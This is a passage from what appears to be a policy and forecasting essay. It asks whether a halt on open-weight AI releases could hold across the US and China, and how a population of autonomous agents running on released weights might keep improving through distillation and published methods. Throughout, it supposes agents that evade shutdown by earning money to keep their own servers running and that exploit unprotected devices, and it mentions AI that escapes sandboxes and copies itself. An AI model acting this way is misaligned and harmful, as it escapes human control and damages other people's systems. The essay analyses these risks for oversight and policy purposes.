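The two sides disagree less about distillation than about openness. The letter defends distillation as a normal technique and wants targeted laws against unlawful extraction, and Amodei says he favours the same thing. In the model, their positions on distillation matter more than their views of a ban, because a halt that leaves distillation open mostly slows growth rather than capping it. The letter also asks the government to invest in shared datasets and tools, which would help universities and startups and add to the public material that agents could use after a halt.

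### Whether a halt could hold across countries

No government has proposed a general halt, and the two that matter most are taking different approaches. The White House's voluntary system for reviewing frontier models before release excludes open models. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it explicitly states that nothing in it should be read as restricting open models after their release.

China has supplied the strongest open-weight models since 2025. The Atlantic Council reports that President Xi Jinping made openness explicit state policy on 17 July 2026, when he urged countries to seize the "historic opportunity" of open-source AI. Three months later, his government proposed export controls that could cover the same models. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that the draft would require a licence to export the core technology of a large model,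 including its weights, if the model meets any of three conditions:

- it took at least 10^26 calculations to train
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters
- it ranks in the global top ten on measures such as performance, use or safety

Kimi K3 and three other Chinese models already exceed the parameter limit, though none is thought to have reached the training limit. The ministry's stated reasons include misuse by "non-state actors". Colville's *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble* lists technologies that the draft would prohibit outright, including AI that can escape sandboxes and copy itself with high success rates.

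The draft may restrict very little. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that technology already in the public domain is exempt and that open-source exports would get streamlined procedures, such as automatic licences. According to ChinaTalk, developers have an incentive to publish large models before the rules become final. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) reported on 20 November that a temporary registration requirement was already in force, although the technologies it covers and the activities companies must register were still unsettled.

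Even so, the draft shows that Beijing has its own reasons to keep some models from spreading. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania, told Dawn that if people consider models at the level of Claude Mythos risky, China won't want them to be open either. Amodei thinks China might join testing for biological risks because it shares the danger. Agreement on the few most dangerous models therefore seems much more likely than agreement on all models.

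A shortage of chips could slow releases without any agreement. Since 19 November, an American rule has covered certain overseas data centres that rent large amounts of advanced computing to Chinese companies. *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (VOA, 2026) cites a person familiar with Moonshot's operations, who said that losing all such access could stretch the gap between its major releases from about six months to more than a year. Z.ai (called Zhipu in the article) had planned GLM-5.5 for November and may not publish it until 2027. In the example, the best open weights would fall 15 points behind during a one-year gap, compared with 7.5 during a six-month gap.

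Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that stopping distillation would affect Chinese developers sooner than limiting their computing power. He said stopping distillation would slow the post-training behind their intermediate releases, while computing limits would mainly hold back the pretraining of new flagship models. Agents working after a release halt do no large-scale pretraining, so measures against distillation would affect them far more than a chip shortage would. The shortage may also be temporary, since Z.ai and DeepSeek are working with Huawei to train on Chinese chips.

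A halt requires every developer that can beat the best released weights to take part. In late 2026 few developers can, so an agreement among them is more practical than one covering all AI research. But those weights stay fixed after the halt, while cheaper computing and published methods enable more developers to beat them every year.

### How the forecast could fail

The estimated starting level could be wrong. *How far behind are open models* compares public and private tests and suggests that the gap between open and closed models is almost twice as large as public tests show. In that case, the population would start about 10 points behind the frontier instead of 5. The larger gap would not by itself determine whether growth levels off. More private tests could settle the size of the starting gap, but testers would have to run the open models properly, because some hosting companies serve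 weakened versions.

The self-made gains might not level off. With a limit of 8 points and a half-life of six months, the predicted gains are 4, 2, 1 and 0.5 points in successive half-years. If researchers with a budget equal to the agent population's improved a fixed model by 4 points in the first half-year and 4 more in the second, that would be evidence against the forecast. Epoch's index is too coarse for this check because its range for Kimi K2.6 is 11 points wide, more than the entire predicted gain. Researchers would need to repeat the same held-out tests on successive versions of one model, with enough tasks to detect a change of a point or two.

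They could also take the strongest old release every six months and apply any methods published since. A sudden jump in scores would show that the limit had moved. Waiting to see that jump in real agents would be slower and less reliable, because a hidden population's scores wouldn't be public.

For distillation, the useful experiment is to train copies of the same old student on successively stronger teachers, and one copy only on its own answers. If each new teacher produces a better student, the import term is still contributing to growth. If the students stop improving while the teachers keep improving, the old weights have probably reached their limit, or the teachers have become too advanced for the student to learn from. Repeating the experiment with a smaller student might distinguish these explanations, since it should reach its limit earlier.

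Progress at the frontier may not stay linear either. If it doubled to 30 points a year, a population without distillation would be about twice as far behind after two years as at the current rate. But a population that used distillation to stay twelve months behind would gain 35 points instead of 20. Faster progress could therefore make agents more dangerous to old devices even as they fell further behind the frontier. Epoch's index would show such a change within about a year.

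A leak, or a release by a developer outside the halt, would make the forecast obsolete immediately. The clearest sign would be stronger weights in circulation. If whoever stole the weights kept them private, investigators might notice only that some agents had started doing tasks that no released model could do, however many times it tried.

The index may also be the wrong measure, since it is weak evidence of whether agents can earn money and keep their servers running. A population could gain 8 points and still go bankrupt, or stay level on the index while learning to exploit one kind of unprotected device very well. Estimates of how long agents keep running, what they earn and which machines they lose would measure this ability better than a general capability score.
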